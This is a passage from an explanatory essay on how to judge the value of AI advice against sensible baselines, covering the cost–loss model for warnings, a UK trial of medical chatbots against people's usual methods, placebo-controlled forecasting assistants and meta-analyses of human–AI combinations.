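Neither firm's account meets all four conditions, and no audited record of either profit appears to be public. In February 2026, FutureSearch also published forecasts for 153 Kalshi questions, along with the market prices that differed most from its forecasts. It planned to trade on such forecasts with play money and report whether the trades made a profit. A complete record of such trades, with prices from the live order book, would be more informative than a much larger profit from an account chosen after the results were known.

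## AI advice against what people do without it

Even accurate advice matters only if it changes what someone does, so its baseline should be another course of action. One baseline is whatever the person would have done without the advice. Someone with a bad headache and no chatbot might search the web, call a relative or go to bed. Another baseline is a fixed rule for everyone, such as "always see a doctor", which people can follow without an adviser.

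### The cost–loss model

Weather forecasters use the cost–loss model to compare warnings against fixed rules. Each time, a person either pays a cost C for protection or risks a larger loss L if the event happens. Protection prevents the whole loss.

Suppose frost comes on 30 of 100 nights and destroys 100 units' worth of fruit each time. A warning system catches 21 of the frosts, misses 9 and gives 7 false alarms, so it is right on 84 nights. A grower who follows it pays for protection on 28 nights and loses fruit on 9:

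Average cost per night = (28 × C + 9 × 100) ÷ 100

| Cost of protection | Follow the warnings | Always protect | Never protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 31.4 | 80 | 30 |

If protection costs 20 units, following the warnings saves the grower 5.4 units a night compared with always protecting. If it costs 5, following them more than doubles the grower's costs, because the nine missed frosts cost far more than protecting every night would have.

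A grower should pay for protection whenever the chance of frost exceeds C ÷ L. That chance is 21 in 28, or 75%, after a warning, and 9 in 72, or 12.5%, after a forecast of no frost. A grower whose protection costs 5 units should act on any chance above 5%, and so should protect even without a warning. These warnings are worth following only if protection costs between 12.5 and 75 units.

The cost–loss model has its own version of the skill score, which divides the saving over the best fixed rule by the saving that perfect warnings would bring. When protection costs 20, perfect warnings would cut the grower's average nightly cost from 20 to 6, so the score is 5.4 ÷ 14 = 0.39. When protection costs 5, the score is −1.54. The score peaks at 0.60, when protection costs 30. That peak equals the share of frosts caught (70%) minus the share of frost-free nights with a false alarm (10%), which is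 the measure Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts.

A less accurate system can be more useful. Suppose a more cautious version correctly warns of 29 frosts but gives 40 false alarms, so it is right 59% of the time. Following it would cost the grower with cheap protection 4.45 a night, less than always protecting. It would cost the grower whose protection costs 20 a night 14.80, slightly more than the original system. If the system instead gave calibrated probabilities, each grower could choose when to act.

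Medical advice raises the same problem, because missing an emergency usually does far more harm than an unnecessary visit. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compared 15 symptom checkers, programs that tell people when to seek care, with 91 adults who had no medical background. On 45 invented cases, the adults chose the right level of care 60.9% of the time and the programs 58%. But the programs were better at recognizing emergencies, catching 80.6% of them. They could therefore be the better guide for someone who mainly fears missing an emergency, despite their slightly lower overall accuracy.

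### Chatbots against people's usual methods

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested chatbots against what people normally do at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms.

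Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or to join a control group that could use any source they would normally use. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

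The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models did much worse than the models alone. With any of the models, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which participants overall got right 43% of the time. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed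 a true difference of about five percentage points.

Bean and colleagues compare the 43% with the 20% that random guessing would score. Choosing the same option for every scenario would be a tougher baseline. With ten scenarios and five options, at least one option must be right for two or more scenarios. If one option were right for four, always choosing it would score 40%.

Counting exact matches also treats all mistakes alike, so staying home with a brain hemorrhage counts the same as calling an ambulance for a cold. Bean and colleagues therefore also checked whether people chose too much or too little care. All four groups tended to choose too little, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

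### Where the conversations failed

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants included one in about a third of their final answers, so the larger drop came after the models had suggested a relevant condition.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

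Many participants also left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never added any more symptoms. In another case, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room.

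The test's design explains part of the gap between the models alone and people using them. The models received a complete written description, which no patient at home has ready. An answer also counted as correct if any listed condition was right, which favors long lists. If each condition had an independent one-in-three chance of being right, a list of one would succeed 33% of the time and a list of five 87%. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average after using a chatbot.

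Neither problem affects the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring. That comparison is the important one for a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot. However, the participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might try harder with either method.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people, and a developer who tested only with them would have missed most of the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates. Its results in each scenario also did little to predict people's results there.

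### Does the result hold for newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now far out of date. No published trial appears to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026, so it is not yet known whether the result still holds. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on the Bean trial for evidence of how patients use chatbots. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* has a similar design, with 6,360 participants and ordinary internet search as the baseline, but that trial ended in July 2025, also before the current models came out.

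Newer models do well at judging urgency on their own. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six recent models recommended an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time on 60 written cases. The cases and scoring differ from those in the Bean trial, and no patients took part. When the cases used everyday language and gave only symptoms, like the sparse descriptions Bean's participants often gave, the models recommended too little care slightly more often than too much (103 times versus 94). When the cases also included medical data, the models recommended too little care 34 times and too much 76 times.

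Two other studies from 2026 did not compare a chatbot with what people do without one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used either of two specialized chatbots more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment than people who used a plainer one. This supports the specialized design, but it can't show that a chatbot is better than preparing in the usual way. A Google study with 98 real patients, covered in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), had no comparison group. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, which is reassuring about safety but doesn't show whether patients benefited.

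*Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses ordinary practice as its baseline. A large public hospital in Sichuan, China, gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot when they booked appointments, and the researchers linked its use to clinical records. This design can detect effects that invented scenarios would miss. For example, a chatbot trained to be cautious about medicines may lead patients to ask for more tests instead. The study measures what happens around a consultation, so it doesn't test whether people at home can judge how urgent their symptoms are.

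Chatbots can greatly help people with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the control group. For one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Students probably know better than the public which symptoms to report. The diseases were also less familiar than those in the Bean trial, where web searches and common knowledge were strong alternatives to a chatbot. Bean and colleagues warn that their results might differ for rare conditions.

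A better interface might also fix much of the problem. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is a trial comparing a standard chatbot with a structured one meant to overcome incomplete descriptions and misunderstood advice. If the standard chatbot is still worse than a web search, the structured one could outperform it without being better than the search.

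The "usual methods" baseline is changing. Few of the control group's searches in 2024 would have returned an AI summary. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. In a repeat of the trial today, many people in the control group would probably use AI if allowed. The researchers would have to ban AI use in that group to measure the value of AI over older methods, because otherwise they would be measuring the value of one particular chatbot over people's current habits.

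### What a placebo assistant controls for

Even when people with an AI assistant do better than people without one, the advice may not be the reason. An assistant might make people spend longer on a question or take it more seriously. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the control group a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including Tetlock, used a similar idea to test forecasting assistants in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities more than five weeks ahead, including a US share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble. Everyone had to consult an assistant at least once, on web pages that looked the same.

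- The helpful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates.
- The poor assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident.
- The placebo was a much weaker model with instructions not to give any forecasts.

The table gives the average error, in units that make the six questions comparable. Lower is better.

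| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Helpful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The helpful assistant reduced the error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Yet when the researchers asked both assistants directly for forecasts, the poor one was further from the truth on all six questions. Its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true figure, while the helpful assistant's was 20% too high.

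One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. Some participants seem to have confused this quantity with Bitcoin's price, which is smaller by many orders of magnitude. The poor assistant's forecast was 57% too high, but it gave its users a rough idea of the right scale, and they were less likely to make this mistake. The helpful assistant's forecast was no further off, at 49% too low. Schoenegger and colleagues are unsure why its users still did slightly worse than the placebo group on this question.

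With the Bitcoin question left out, the helpful assistant reduced the error significantly more than the poor one, by 0.27 compared with 0.19. Even then, about 70% of the benefit didn't depend on good advice. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out after seeing the data, so this result needs to be replicated.

The placebo controls for the effort of using an assistant and for any boost from believing that an AI is helping. But it was also a weaker model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts. A better placebo would have been GPT-4 Turbo told to discuss the questions without giving any numbers. The poor assistant is a better control for the quality of the advice, since it also used GPT-4 Turbo and gave numbers.

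No group worked without an assistant. The weak chatbot might have distracted people, which would make the other two assistants look better than they are. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants could even have made people less accurate than working alone, but consider this unlikely. The possibility is worth testing because chatbot users in the Bean trial named fewer relevant conditions than people using their usual methods.

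Persistence, or forecasting no change, would have been another useful baseline. The assistants had no internet access, and their training data ended in April 2023. The helpful assistant's own forecast of the ruble's exchange rate was 15% too low. Anyone who looked up the current rate and gave it as their forecast would have done better unless the rate moved by more than 15% in under six weeks.

Poor advice may improve individual forecasts but make a crowd's median forecast worse. Schoenegger and colleagues also scored each group's median forecasts. Without the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.15 for the placebo group, 0.11 for the helpful assistant's group and 0.28 for the poor assistant's group. The poor assistant probably pushed everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so their errors no longer canceled out. With the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant's group had the most accurate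 medians, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

### The better of the person and the AI

An AI assistant can improve people's decisions and still be a poor use of AI if the AI alone would have decided better. The strongest baseline for joint work is therefore the better of two results, the person's alone and the AI's alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

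| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If results follow a bell curve, 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. People working with AI did worse than the stronger baseline in both analyses. The intervals overlap, so the newer figure is not evidence that the gap has grown.

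Most experiments leave out the harder comparison, since only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis (about 9%) came with a test of the AI alone. The experiments that included one may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. But the 2024 analysis, which didn't use this process, found the same pattern.

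A person who works with a more accurate AI can easily make its results worse. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a person overrules it on 20 of them. Even if those 20 include all ten of the AI's mistakes, the person fixes ten answers and spoils ten, so the total stays at 90. The person beats the AI only if more than half of their changes are correct.

People can also accept answers they should have rejected. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin conditions, without telling them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall but led them to trust wrong answers. In an experiment like this, the overall gain depends on how often the model is wrong. If a right answer raises a physician's accuracy by 20 percentage points and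 a wrong one lowers it by 30, the model improves average accuracy only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

The "better of the two" baseline is slightly too strong, because researchers choose the better performer after seeing the results. If a person and an AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent trials, the higher average will exceed their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations through luck. That is much less than the 0.35 in the 2026 analysis. An organization could avoid the problem by using earlier cases to choose between the person and the AI, then comparing the combination with that choice on new cases.

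AI alone is also not always an option. In the Bean trial, the models scored 95% when given the full scenario. That shows how much room there was for improvement, but patients at home could not have got this result, because someone had to describe the symptoms. Where the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the relevant baseline is the doctor working without AI.

Combining people and AI does sometimes work better than using either alone. The 2024 analysis found gains where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may differ in other ways. A fixed formula can also combine human and AI forecasts, as in the successful blend of the AIA Forecaster with market prices, so nobody has to judge when the AI is wrong.
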